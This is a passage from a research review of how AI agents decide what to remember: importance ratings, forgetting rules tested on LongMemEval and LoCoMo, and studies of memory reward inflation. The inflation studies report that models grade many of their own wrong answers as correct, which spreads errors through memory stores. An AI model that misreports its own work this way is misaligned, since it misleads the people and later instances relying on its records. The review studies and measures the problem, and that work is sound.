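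There is even less evidence on emotion. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of research on whether language models have states that resemble good or bad feelings, found that none of the papers it covered tested whether such states bias a model's attention, memory or judgment. Nobody seems to have measured how emotional wording in an entry, as opposed to an emotional state in the rater, affects importance scores either, except with prompts that explicitly reward emotion.

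*Selective Forgetting in an Artificial Memory System* (Clavis, 2026) is an unreviewed web report by an AI agent on 31 days of its own notes. It claims that the agent kept two self-related topics, family and identity, much more deeply than eight others, with averages of 0.88 and 0.38 on the agent's own scale. The report contains no importance ratings, and its comparison relies on one agent's files and that agent's own scripts. It also claims a p-value below 0.01, but shuffling ten topics split two against eight can't produce one below 1 in 45.

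It is also unclear whether models' importance ratings cluster at the high end of the scale. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) measures inflated scores in memory stores, but those scores are agents' grades of whether their own answers were correct. Gao and colleagues plan to release their data, which should contain thousands of importance decisions along with the agents' goals. Anyone could then check how the ratings are distributed and whether memories that mention the goal score higher, although those memories could also differ from the rest in other ways.

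### A test with matched entries

A direct test needs pairs of entries that differ only in whether they mention the agent's aim. A researcher could start with 200 facts of the kind that agents write down and put each one into three wordings of equal length:

- "Invoice tests fail if a run crosses midnight. Found during the checkout speed-up."
- "Invoice tests fail if a run crosses midnight. Found during the newsletter redesign."
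- "Invoice tests fail if a run crosses midnight. Found early in the afternoon."

All three give a later instance the same warning. The researcher then has half of the agents work on the checkout page and the other half on the newsletter. For an agent working on checkout, the checkout and newsletter wordings form a matched pair, in which only the checkout wording mentions its own aim. For an agent working on the newsletter, the roles are reversed. Since each sentence appears in both roles, a general tendency to consider checkout pages more important than newsletters cancels out. The researcher would calculate two figures:

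own-aim gap = average rating of entries naming the agent's task − average rating of entries naming the other task

any-aim gap = average rating of entries naming either task − average rating of entries naming no task

A model might give high ratings to anything that sounds like a project, whether or not it is working on that project. This would produce an any-aim gap but no own-aim gap.

Every rater would get the same request to rate the note's importance from 1 to 10, with no examples and no mention of goals.

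| Rater | What the rater reads | What the ratings would show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in the middle of its task | The whole session and the entry | Whether the current task affects the score |
| The same model in a new call | Only the entry | Whether the wording alone affects the score |
| Another model in a new call | Only the entry | Whether other models react to the wording in the same way |
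| People | Only the entry, or the entry and a description of the task | Whether human readers make the same distinction |

Raters who see only the entry have no task of their own, so they can only show an any-aim gap. If the agent shows an own-aim gap mid-task and people who know the task don't, the task has affected the model's ratings in a way it doesn't affect people's. If both show the gap, the model may be copying a human habit, which could still be a mistake.

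The researcher should copy the session at a fixed point and have each copy rate one entry, so that no rating affects another. Repeating each rating five times would average out some of the randomness in the model's answers. The researcher could also collect the ratings again after the agent finishes the task. If entries about the task are no longer rated higher, the unfinished task probably caused the gap, and an agent that saved its scores during the task would have stored the higher ones.

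The three wordings have the same number of words, which controls for length. To control for emotion, the researcher could have people who don't know the purpose of the test rate how emotional each wording is, then drop the facts whose wordings get different ratings. Novelty is harder to control because an agent that has spent hours on checkout has read the word dozens of times and has a store full of checkout entries. The checkout wording is therefore less novel to it, and if the model rates novel entries higher, this could hide a preference for its own task. The researcher could fill the store with equal numbers of entries about both tasks and use only the facts whose wordings are about equally similar to their closest stored entry.

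The test also needs a check that it can detect a preference. The researcher could run it again with a prompt that tells the model to favour its current task. If there is still no own-aim gap, a gap of zero with the neutral prompt is weak evidence that the model has no preference.

With 200 pairs and a standard deviation of about 1.5 points in their differences, the standard error of the average gap is 1.5 / √200, or about 0.11, so the test could detect a gap of around 0.3. The researcher should also count how many entries a fixed threshold keeps, which the average gap doesn't show. The invented cases below each have ten pairs, and the system stores every entry that scores 5 or more.

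| Ratings when the entry names the other task | Ratings when it names the agent's task | Average gap | Entries kept, other task | Entries kept, agent's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six 4s, four 8s | Six 5s, four 9s | 1.0 | 4 | 10 |
| Ten 7s | Ten 8s | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Six 4s, four 8s | Four 4s, two 5s, four 8s | 0.2 | 4 | 6 |

A one-point gap in average rating between entries about the current goal and other entries can change most of what the system stores or none of it, and a 0.2-point gap can change more than a one-point gap. If models crowd their ratings near the top of the scale, the average gap would understate how strongly the ratings favor entries about the goal, because an entry already rated 10 can't go any higher.

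The researcher should also have the agent choose five of ten notes to keep, without scoring them, because its choices may not match its scores. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), 13 models summarised medical abstracts, sections of scientific papers and meeting transcripts at lengths from 200 words down to 10, on the assumption that a model drops the least important information first. The models were consistent in what they kept, but their answers didn't match this when they were asked directly how important each topic was. An agent could therefore rate both wordings equally and still keep the one about its own task.

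A researcher can't use these pairs to learn how models rate statements of an aim, such as "Finish the rest, then measure", because removing the aim leaves nothing to rate. The researcher would instead need to run later sessions with and without each note to measure how much it helps, then compare the ratings of goals and facts that helped equally. The result would depend heavily on the choice of later sessions. If they were all unrelated to the checkout note, for example, almost any score for that note would look too high.

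## The LongMemEval study: does present relevance predict later need?

A model that gives high ratings to entries about its current task does little harm if later sessions need the same entries. The online shop's agent is right to have kept the checkout note when it returns to the checkout page on Tuesday, but on Thursday, when the invoice build is failing, it needs a different note. Testing how well present relevance predicts later need requires a record of what someone asked later. LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, provides one, and for nearly all of its 500 questions it marks the turns that contain the evidence for the answer. *Learning What to Remember: A Cognitively Grounded Multi-Factor Value Model for Agentic Memory* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) uses these marks to compare rules for deciding what to keep.

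### Seven factors and one value

Chen and Cheng criticise the 1 to 10 rating in Generative Agents as ad hoc, with hand-set weights. They propose a value computed from seven factors, each ranging from 0 to 1, drawn from psychological research on what people remember.

| Factor | How the system computes it | Used on real data? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional intensity | Strength of feeling × arousal, estimated from the wording | Yes |
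| Goal relevance | (1 + similarity to the current goal) / 2 | Yes |
| Relevance to the user | (1 + similarity to the average of the user's turns) / 2 | Yes |
| Reliability | A fixed rule that puts the user's statements above the model's | Yes |
| Value alignment | Match with a profile of values | No, set to 0 |
| Task utility | A model's judgment of how much the entry helps a task succeed | No, set to 0 |
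| Past use | r / (1 + r), where r is the number of retrievals | No, set to 0 |

Similarity here compares the embeddings of two texts and runs from −1 to 1. The value of an entry is a weighted sum:

V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₇f₇

Suppose, with invented inputs, that the shop's agent scores Monday's invoice note while working on the checkout page. The note's similarity to the session's topic is 0.2, so its goal relevance is (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.60. Its similarity to the average of the user's turns is 0.3, which gives 0.65 by the same formula. Its emotional intensity is 0.20 because "fail" is a mildly negative word, and its reliability is 0.50 because the agent wrote it. With every weight at 1, V = 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.65 + 0.50 = 1.95.

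The checkout note might get 0.05, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.50, a total of 2.20, so it ranks higher. If the agent could measure goal relevance against Thursday's question about the invoice build, the invoice note's goal relevance might rise to 0.85 and the checkout note's fall to 0.55. The invoice note would then rank higher, with 2.20 against 1.90 for the checkout note.

To decide what to delete, the system combines V with age and use, and drops the entries with the highest forget scores first:

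forget score = (age in days)^0.7 × 1 / (1 + r) × 1 / (1 + β × V)

The constant β sets how strongly an entry's value, V, protects it from being forgotten. With β at 1, after three days without a retrieval, the invoice note scores 2.16 / 2.95 = 0.73 and the checkout note 2.16 / 3.20 = 0.67, so the invoice note is forgotten first. A single retrieval halves an entry's forget score. V would have to rise from 1.95 to 4.90 to halve the invoice note's score, and the four working factors can't add up to that much. Like OpenClaw's recall counts, the formula therefore favours whatever the agent keeps looking up. Chen and Cheng didn't test the formula on the chat histories, where they ranked turns by V alone.

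### The oracle and the blind condition

The study used the 479 questions that have at least one marked turn. Each comes with a history of about 500 turns. For each question, the system scored every turn and kept the top 30%, and the study counted how many of the marked turns were among them. A random choice would keep 30% of the marked turns on average.

The weights came from a search that started with every weight at 1, changed some at random, and kept the change if more of the evidence survived. The researchers ran the search on half of the cases, tested the result on the other half, and repeated this for 20 different splits.

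They also ran the whole test in two conditions that differ only in what counts as the goal:

- **Oracle.** Goal relevance is a turn's similarity to the question that the benchmark will ask later.
- **Blind.** Goal relevance is a turn's similarity to the average of the user's turns in the ongoing session. This is roughly the session's topic, which is what an agent knows when it decides what to keep.

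| What the system ranked turns by | Evidence kept, oracle | Evidence kept, blind |
|---|---|---|
| Four factors, learned weights | 0.993 | 0.770 |
| Four factors, equal weights | 0.939 | 0.657 |
| Relevance to the user only | 0.518 | 0.518 |
| Reliability only | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Recency | – | 0.368 |
| Random choice | – | 0.300 |
| Goal relevance only | 0.979 | 0.286 |
| Emotional intensity only | 0.201 | 0.201 |

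Selecting memories by goal relevance kept nearly all of the evidence needed later when the scores could use the future question. When the scores could use only the session's topic, it kept slightly less than random selection did. This topic-only result varied by about 0.02 between splits, so it is indistinguishable from chance.

The oracle figure measures search, since it comes from ranking turns by their similarity to the question. An agent can't rank turns this way when it decides what to delete, because it doesn't have the question yet. Chen and Cheng warn that almost any similarity measure will look excellent on a benchmark that lets a forgetting rule see the question.

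### What the learned weights reward

In the blind condition, the search gave reliability a weight of 0.64, emotional intensity 0.55, relevance to the user 0.23 and goal relevance 0.00. The search can't set a weight below zero, so 0.00 means that similarity to the session's topic was either useless or slightly harmful once the other factors were included. With these weights, the invoice note scores 0.58 and now ranks above the checkout note, which scores 0.53, but only because "fail" is a more emotional word than any in the checkout note.

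The learned weights seem to amount to keeping what the user said. When the budget was 50% instead of 30%, their advantage disappeared, and the factor-based rules kept between 0.87 and 0.90 of the evidence. Users write about half of the turns in a chat, so at that budget, keeping all of their turns and none of the assistant's would probably do about as well. Reliability doesn't help choose among the user's turns when there isn't room for all of them, which may be why emotional intensity got a large weight although it did worse than chance by itself. Chen and Cheng don't test this explanation. They did replace the weighted sum with a small neural network that can combine factors in more complicated ways, but it kept 0.773 of the evidence, which is no real improvement.

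### From user chats to an agent's notes

The study measures goal relevance as the similarity between two texts. A model rating the invoice note could do better by reasoning that the tests took up forty minutes on Monday and will fail again, even if the note barely resembles the checkout work. It could also do worse if hours of checkout work led it to rate everything else as unimportant. The study didn't use a model as the rater, so its results don't show which is more likely.

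The study also left out some factors, including task utility, which Chen and Cheng call arguably the most direct signal of an entry's usefulness. They had to set it to 0 because it needs a model as judge. They also point out that a session's average is only one way to represent a goal. An explicit task description might carry more information.

The histories are conversations with users, so the evidence is mostly things people mentioned about themselves, and the final question may be unrelated to the session in which they mentioned them. A coding agent often continues a task from its previous session, and then relevance to that task is a good guide to what will be needed in the new session. Chen and Cheng expect that goal relevance and task utility might be more useful for coding agents. Their best factor, a preference for the user's words, would also help little there, because the agent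 writes nearly all of its notes itself, so the rule gives no way to rank them.

The study did not generate answers. For a retained turn to help answer a question, a search still has to find it and the model has to use it correctly.

### When a model does the rating

*MemSIF* (Luo, Xu and Yang, 2026) studies ratings closer to the importance scores that agents use. It uses LoCoMo, the benchmark of long conversations on which Zhang and colleagues tested A-MAC. GPT-4o read each evidence turn with the two turns before it and, without seeing the later question, rated from 1 to 3 whether the turn was worth storing. In a separate step, it saw the question and rated how useful the same turn was for answering it.

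In 430 of the 1,035 cases where a turn later proved critical (41.55%), GPT-4o had given it less than the top rating. A system that stored only top-rated turns would have lost them. But Luo and colleagues rated only turns that some question needed, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o rates critical turns higher than others. It gave the top rating to about 58% of critical turns, which would make it a useful rater if it gave that rating to 10% of all other turns, but no better than chance if it gave it to 58% of them. The rater also had no task of its own, so the result concerns the difficulty of predicting, when a memory is written, whether it will be needed, and not any bias towards present goals.

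They also report that fewer answers were correct when they kept only the highest-rated evidence. Accuracy was 56% with all of the evidence, 40% with the top eight turns and 31% with the top two. The drop is hard to interpret because LoCoMo has on average about 1.4 evidence turns per question. Keeping eight should remove almost nothing, so something other than the ratings must explain much of the drop.

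### Where other tests agree and disagree

Huang (2026), *What Should an Agent Remember?*, separates two decisions that the oracle condition mixes, which facts to keep and which to retrieve. An agent sees ten short facts, keeps five by a rule that doesn't depend on the question, and searches those five once the question arrives. Under every search rule tested, recall never exceeded the share of needed facts that the agent had kept. An agent that kept the most recent five never found a fact followed by six or more others. A memory that kept all ten facts and used the question to search them scored 68.7 percentage points higher than one that kept five and returned the most recent of those. When both memories held the same five facts, using the question gave a lead of only 15.5 points, so the rest of the 68.7-point lead came from searching facts that the other memory had discarded.

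Li, Banerjee and Che (2026), in *EMBER*, did generate answers. They used LongMemEval's histories with a tighter limit of 8,192 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Random choice kept 6% of the evidence, recency 15% and a salience score 21%. They also trained a model to choose passages, using later answers as feedback. It kept 32%, more than any of the fixed rules, but still lost about two thirds of the evidence that later questions needed. Answers based on its choices had an F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.45 when the store held all of the evidence.

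The clearest disagreement comes from *Learning What Not to Forget* (Lia and Mazumder, 2026), which measures rules by AUC, the probability that a rule ranks a needed item above an unneeded one, so 0.5 is chance. On LongMemEval, a rule that never saw the question and preferred text close to the average of the stored text reached 0.752, while recency reached 0.527. Closeness to a topic can therefore predict later need if the whole history is about that topic. This fits the 0.518 that Chen and Cheng got for relevance to the user, which compares a turn with everything the user has said. But the same rule fell to 0.414 on LoCoMo, below chance. A small trained scorer did better across the two benchmarks, scoring 0.708 on LongMemEval and 0.829 on LoCoMo.

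Lia and Mazumder also tested their scorer on an agent's own work, in 168 tasks with simulated apps where the agent needs details such as an access token it received at login. The agent completed 44.0% of tasks with its full history, 41.1% when the scorer chose which older steps to keep, and 34.5% when it kept the most recent ones. On the hardest tasks, keeping the most recent steps did better than using the scorer, with 17.5% completed against 14.3%. Each test stays within one task, so the present goal and the later need are the same, and the results don't show how well the scorer would work for an agent that changes tasks.

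Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, doubt that any single number can predict whether a memory will be needed. They reserved a few places in the model's context for memories chosen at random, which let them measure how much each memory improved an answer. This benefit separated needed from unneeded memories with an AUC of 0.784 for the question on which they measured it, but only 0.581 when they averaged it over questions. They then checked whether scores from half of a conversation's questions predicted what a memory would contribute to the other half. No score that ignored the question had a correlation above 0.10. On LoCoMo, 77 of 109 needed memories mattered for only one question in thirty, so an average over questions hides nearly all of their usefulness.

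This result seems to conflict with the 0.770 that Chen and Cheng's learned weights retained. The two are compatible if those weights pick out the kind of turn that LongMemEval's questions are about, as A-MAC's content-type rule did on LoCoMo. Knowing that questions will be about what the user said narrows the choice, but it doesn't identify which statement they will be about.

Behnam and Wang also found that methods that learn from outcomes can miss needed memories because search never returns them. In their tests, ordinary search never returned 54% of the needed memories on LongMemEval and 67% on LoCoMo. Simsek's Memory Worth would leave all of these at 0.5, the same score as a memory that was never needed.

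### Writing with a goal in mind

Present goals can also shape the text of an entry. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Interpreting at Write Time*, had five models summarise the records of a client relationship. Some summaries were written for one of four goals, such as managing risk or watching competitors, and others were neutral accounts of what had happened. GPT-5 mini, one of the five, graded answers based on each summary from 1 to 5. On questions that belonged to a goal, the summary written for that goal scored 3.68, and the summaries written for the other goals averaged 3.15. The neutral summary scored higher than both, at 3.93, and the goal's own summary beat it only on questions about competitors.

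Sadowski and Chudziak got their highest score, 3.97, by writing four summaries, one per goal, and reading them together. But those summaries led to longer answers, and after adjusting for length, their advantage over the neutral summary was no longer significant. The comparison used eight questions about two short sets of records, which the researchers wrote themselves, and one model did all the grading.

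An agent can avoid part of the problem by deleting less. *What Should an Agent Forget?* describes a system that keeps the full record and lets a model select from it after the question arrives. When the researchers hid the question from that model, accuracy fell by 11.5 to 18 percentage points on three sets of questions. But the model has to reread the stored history for each question, and for LongMemEval the researchers gave it only the sessions that held the evidence.

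How much this matters depends on the size of the store. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports that different ways of writing memories give similar results with about 30 to 60 records per user, but that the differences become large over longer histories. An agent in its first week can keep both of Monday's notes and use Thursday's search to find the relevant one, but after a year of daily work it may have to choose between them before anyone has asked about invoices.

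## Memory reward inflation: agents that grade their own records

Some agents also store each finished task as a question, an answer and a self-grade, the agent's own judgment of whether the answer was right. Anyone with an answer key could check a self-grade at once, whereas no one can check an importance score when it is assigned, because the entry is needed only later, if ever. Later instances use the self-grade to choose which old answers to read and how far to rely on them. Agents rarely have an answer key while working, so the self-grade is often the only grade available. But a model gives an answer because it finds that answer plausible, and it will probably still find it plausible when grading it a moment later.

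In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues measured how often models pass their own mistakes. They had models answer factual questions and grade the answers without seeing the correct ones, and then compared the grades with the truth. Their main figure is leniency, the probability that a model grades an answer as correct when it is wrong:

leniency = wrong answers graded correct / all wrong answers

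| Model | Leniency | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.54 | 0.49 to 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.36 to 0.47 |

The researchers didn't determine the correct answers the same way for every model, so they don't treat the table as a ranking. They conclude only that models from two companies accept many of their own mistakes, as does the full-sized GPT-5.4.

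The figure for Haiku doesn't match the counts in the researchers' later experiments, which used a store of 300 Haiku answers. Of these, 144 had a passing grade, but only 15 of the 144 were right. The correlations they report for this store fit a total of 16 right answers, which would mean Haiku passed 129 of its 284 wrong answers, a leniency of 0.45.

Haiku also passed 15 of its 16 right answers, so its grades contained some information. But it got only about 5% of these questions right, so nine in ten of the answers it passed were wrong. If an agent graded just as leniently but got 90% of its answers right, only about 5% of the answers it passed would be wrong. Self-grades are therefore least reliable on tasks the agent is bad at, where it most needs help from memory.

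### How a high grade spreads an error

Asadolahi and colleagues define an entry's influence as the chance that a search returns it, multiplied by the trust the reader places in it. A high grade can raise either factor.

For search, they assume that the chance of returning an entry is proportional to e^(grade / T). T is a temperature, and a low temperature makes the search concentrate on the highest grades. Right entries have a grade of 1. Wrong entries have a grade of b, which is 0 if the grading is accurate and 1 if the agent passes all its mistakes. With W wrong entries and R right ones:

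wrong entries' share of retrievals = W × e^(b/T) / (W × e^(b/T) + R × e^(1/T))

Suppose the online shop's agent has stored 100 past repairs, 10 of them wrong, and T is 0.5. With accurate grades, each correct entry has a weight of e² = 7.39 and each wrong one a weight of 1. The wrong entries' share of the total weight is 10 / (10 + 90 × 7.39), or about 1.5%. If the agent grades all its mistakes as correct, every entry has a weight of 7.39, and the share rises to 10%.

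| Grade of the wrong entries | Share of retrievals, T = 0.5 | Share of retrievals, T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

At a temperature of 0.5, full inflation makes the agent retrieve wrong entries 6.75 times as often. At 0.25, it retrieves them about 49 times as often, because a lower temperature makes the search rely more on grades, so wrong grades affect it more. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that the factor can't exceed e^(b/T), and it comes close to this limit when wrong entries are rare.

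Wrong entries also make up 10% of the store. In this model, full inflation removes the protection that accurate grades would give, so the search does only as well as one that ignores grades. It would do worse only if wrong entries had higher grades than right ones, which the formula rules out.

Grades can also matter when they don't affect the search. Suppose the search returns old repairs purely by similarity and shows each one with its grade. If the later instance gives a weight of 0.8 to a repair marked correct and 0.2 to one marked incorrect, a wrong repair with a passing grade has four times the influence it would have with an accurate grade. If grades affect both search and trust, the two factors multiply, and wrong repairs in this example would have 27 times the influence they should.

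The researchers call the whole pattern the Echo Gap. It requires that wrong entries have inflated grades and that the most inflated ones also have the most influence on later work. The researchers find both in their factual stores when the search ranks by grade. The second finding is nearly automatic, though, because a wrong entry's inflation equals its grade, and a search that ranks by grade returns high-graded entries more often.

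### Why a stronger judge did not repair the grades

Correcting the grades requires information about each entry besides its grade. A formula applied to the grades alone, such as subtracting the same amount from all of them, gives two entries with the same grade the same new grade, even if one is right and the other wrong.

One source of such information is a second model, or judge, that grades the entries again. If the system moves each grade halfway toward the judge's, a wrong repair that the agent graded 1 stays at 1 when the judge also gives it a 1, and falls to 0.5 when the judge gives it a 0. The judge therefore helps only if it catches mistakes the agent missed. Asadolahi and colleagues' Error-Independence Assumption requires that the judge's scores track the truth and that its errors have little correlation with the errors in the self-grades.

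They also derive how much a repair can achieve at best. Let β measure how strongly the judge repeats the agent's grading errors, and let v be the variance of the judge's other errors divided by the variance of the agent's errors. Then:

largest share of the error variance that a repair can remove = (1 − β)² / ((1 − β)² + v)

When v is 0.5, a judge that repeats none of the agent's errors can remove 67% of the variance. That falls to 33% when β is 0.5 and to 2% when β is 0.9. If β is 1 or more, any repair adds error. By the researchers' formula, a judge that repeats some of the agent's errors can still help a little, although they describe independence as a necessary condition.

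They tested several judges on the store of Haiku answers. Before any repair, the correlation between grades and truth was 0.22.

| Judge | Correlation of its scores with truth | Correlation of its errors with the self-grades' errors | Correlation of repaired grades with truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering again to see whether it is consistent | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Haiku, prompted to be adversarial | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
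| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, larger models tracked the truth better, but the errors of the two larger models were also more like Haiku's. The smallest model's errors differed from Haiku's mostly because its scores were unrelated to the truth, and using them made the grades worse. Combining the three models in a panel didn't help either, since the errors of the two larger models had a correlation of 0.69. When all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

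The check against evidence did much better because it looked up outside information instead of asking another model what seemed plausible. It lowered the grades of 123 entries but none of the 15 correct ones that had passed. Of the 21 entries that still passed, 15 were correct (71%, up from 10%). Lowering 123 grades at random worsened the correlation with truth by 0.16, so the gain came from which entries the check marked down.

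This result depends a good deal on the task, since people can look up the answer to a factual question. The researchers tested only one evidence-based method and judges from only one outside family, and newer models have come out since. The experiment shows that a stronger model isn't automatically more independent, but some model might still be able to do the job.

### The text-to-SQL test

Asadolahi and colleagues then tested whether better grades improve an agent's work. They used the 1,534 questions in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark about databases. The agent answers each question by writing a query in the database language SQL, which counts as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query.

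For each question, the agent searches its memory for the four most similar past questions. A planning step reads them with their stored grades, and another step writes the query. The same model then grades the query, and the system stores both. The grade never affects the search, so it can only influence how much the agent relies on the memories it retrieves.

In a second version, a program called LUCID lowers the grade from 1 to 0 when a query shows signs of being wrong. It flags a query that crashes, times out, gives different results when run twice, returns nothing when the question expects an answer, or filters on a name that isn't in the question. For example, if someone asks the shop's agent for May's unpaid invoices and the query filters on "Berlin", the agent has probably copied that word from an old query. These checks don't need the right answer or another call to a model.

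| Version of the agent | First task order | Second task order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Memory with self-grades | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Memory with grades corrected by LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

LUCID's advantage over plain self-grades was statistically significant in both task orders. It missed most wrong queries, but 90% of the queries it flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all stored queries. The researchers show that a checker helps whenever more than half of its flags are correct, if the benefit of marking down a wrong entry equals the harm of marking down a right one.

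The experiment has no version that shows the old queries without grades, so it doesn't measure how much harm the inflated grades did. Memory with self-grades did better than no memory, so the inflation didn't cancel out the benefit of remembering. LUCID's gain could come from giving the planner new information about which queries had failed.

The self-grades gave the planner very little information about whether a query was right. The agent passed 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its right ones. About 42% of the queries it passed were wrong, compared with 46% of all queries.

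The researchers also argue that errors compound in this agent, because it reads wrong queries, makes more mistakes and stores those too. The agent's error rate was 32% when none of the four queries it retrieved was a mistake that had passed, and 61% when all four were. Using these figures, their model of the loop predicts that 45% of passed entries will end up wrong, while they calculate 28% without feedback. They observed 42%, and conclude that feedback explains why it was higher than 28%.

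There is a simpler explanation. Their calculation without feedback uses an error rate of 32%, but the agent with no memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. With that error rate and the same grading, the share of passed entries that are wrong is:

(0.476 × 0.76) / (0.476 × 0.76 + 0.524 × 0.90) = 0.43

Even with no feedback, this is close to the observed 42%. The 32% may be low because questions that resemble past successes are easier. Error rates rose with bad memories within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, but questions at the same level can still differ in how hard they are for this agent. The trust effect is plausible, but this test doesn't isolate it.

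### Copying errors without any score

Errors can also spread through a store that has no scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, started a memory store with ten records about a made-up fact, such as a company's revenue. In the main experiment, nine of the ten had the same wrong figure, which differed from the true one by a single digit. At each of 150 steps, the system drew eight records at random, asked the model the question and added its answer to the store. The system never deleted anything or told the model that some records might be wrong.

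They ran this 44 times with each of five small models. In 173 of the 220 runs, more than half of the final records were false. Only 8 runs ended with between 31% and 51% false records, compared with about 45 if the runs had been spread evenly. In most of the rest, the store had largely corrected itself.

Two runs with Google's Gemma 3 show that the same memory store can end up mostly true or mostly false. In both, seven of the first eight records the model read were false. In one run it answered correctly anyway and went on to write the true figure 148 times out of 150, and 7% of the records ended up false. In the other it copied the wrong figure and never wrote the true one, and 99% of the records ended up false.

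Chen and colleagues measured how often each model copies the false value, depending on how many of the eight records contain it. They then simulated the process using only these probabilities, and the results came close to the real share of runs that ended with mostly false records. For Gemma, the simulated share was 61% and the real share was 68%. With one model, half of the 20 runs that began with only one false record in ten ended with mostly false records.

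Picking records by similarity to the question instead of at random made the outcome more extreme. The share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% when one starting record in ten was false, but rose to 100% when nine in ten were. The similarity search kept returning the same records, so the store moved toward whichever answer was more common at the start. The search couldn't favour the true figure, because the question contains neither number.

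Chen and colleagues also tried several remedies, and these are the part of the study closest to scoring:

- They added 15 true records over the 150 steps. With three runs per model, 47% of runs ended mostly false without the additions, 40% when the true records came last, 33% when they were spread evenly and 20% when they came first. The order held up in a larger test.
- They admitted new answers only if these agreed with the majority. When most of the starting records were false, this kept out the corrections, and every model's store ended up about 99% false.
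- They marked where each record came from. This made no difference unless the mark was correlated with the truth.

The majority rule failed for the same reason as the panel of judges. It relied on agreement among the agent's own earlier answers, and agreement among sources that share an error isn't evidence against the error.

The experiment uses one invented fact that the model couldn't have learned in training, which makes copying more likely. The researchers repeated it with 36 real capital cities. When all eight records gave the wrong city, models copied it 71% of the time for the countries they knew least about and 41% of the time for those they knew best. A shop agent that has to remember when its invoice tests fail is closer to the invented case, because the model learned nothing about the shop in training. But the agent could rerun the tests, while the models in the experiment had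 no way to check the fact.

### Lessons written after bad luck

An agent can also store a misleading entry even when the outcome is graded correctly. Suppose the shop's agent uses its more reliable build tool, and the build fails because a server happens to be down. Grading the build as a failure is correct, but a lesson such as "use the other tool" would be a mistake.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether models write and follow such lessons. He created 256 imaginary tasks, each with two tools that cost the same. A log of 180 to 365 past runs showed that one tool worked 80 to 93% of the time and the other 50 to 70%. In a scripted earlier run, the agent used one tool and either succeeded or had a temporary failure. A model then wrote a lesson about that run using prompts from ReasoningBank, an existing system that has one prompt for successes and another for failures.

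A new session of the same model saw the log, the result of the last run and one memory, and chose a tool for the next run. The log was enough to make the right choice, because the better tool stayed better after any single result. Nakayashiki tested 11 models and published his protocol before the study's main run, which produced 90,084 valid answers.

| Memory the model read after the better tool had failed by chance | Chose the worse tool |
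|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| A lesson written after a success | 0.4% |
| A lesson written after the failure | 11.6% |

The lesson had an effect only when the last run was reported to have failed. When the last run had succeeded, models that read the failure lesson chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. The effect was also smaller, about 4 percentage points instead of 18, when the log stated that failures were independent of each other. Without that statement, a model could reasonably suspect that the tool was still broken, so not every choice of the worse tool was a clear mistake.

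Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39% of the time with the failure lesson. One of Qwen's lessons was to switch to the other backup tool if the first one fails during a run. In the next session, Qwen applied this to its first choice in a new run, although the earlier failure was over.

Lucky successes did almost no harm. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models with the lesson chose it 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for those with the irrelevant fact. Under ReasoningBank's prompt for failures, the model has to explain why the run failed and how to prevent it, which implies that something was wrong with the decision. This may explain the difference, though Nakayashiki didn't test it directly. Adding a note telling the model to judge the decision by what it knew at the time reduced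 the 11.6% to 7.5%. A single prompt for both outcomes, with the option to say that nothing needs to change, reduced it to 3.1%. No outcome in the study was a sign that a tool had got worse, so these changes might also stop agents from learning when one has.

The study covers one lesson, read once, and the model names a tool without using it. Nakayashiki used language models for most of the work, including the reviews, and reports that no outside person has assessed it.

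*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a bad lesson can come back after it is deleted. An agent follows the lesson, the system stores a record of what the agent did, and a model later derives the same lesson from that record. The paper's system keeps the records of past runs but writes new guidance for each task and discards it afterwards. It had the highest success rate in seven of nine comparisons across three benchmarks and three models. The records can still pass on a mistake, because they show what the agent did while following the bad advice.

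### What carries over to importance scores

The ranking formula works for any number attached to an entry, including importance. Suppose the shop agent's memory holds 100 equally useful notes, 10 of them about checkout. If all of them are rated 0.5, the checkout notes get 10% of retrievals. If the model rates the checkout notes 1 instead, their share at a temperature of 0.5 is 10 × e² / (10 × e² + 90 × e¹), or about 23%. The other notes, including the one about the invoice tests, then get a smaller share. This can happen even if the overrated notes are accurate.

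OpenClaw writes the importance score into the same text files that its agent loads in every session, so a later instance that sees a 9 next to an entry may also trust that entry more. Nobody seems to have measured whether models do this.

It is harder to get an independent score for a memory's importance than for its correctness. A second model that reads the same session could overrate the checkout notes for the same reason as the agent, and one that reads only the entry has little to judge by. Neither can look up the answer, because the evidence that an entry matters is that later sessions need it. Scores based on task outcomes, such as Memory Worth or the one in *RoMeRL* (2026), use this later evidence, but they are independent only if the agent doesn't grade its own outcomes.

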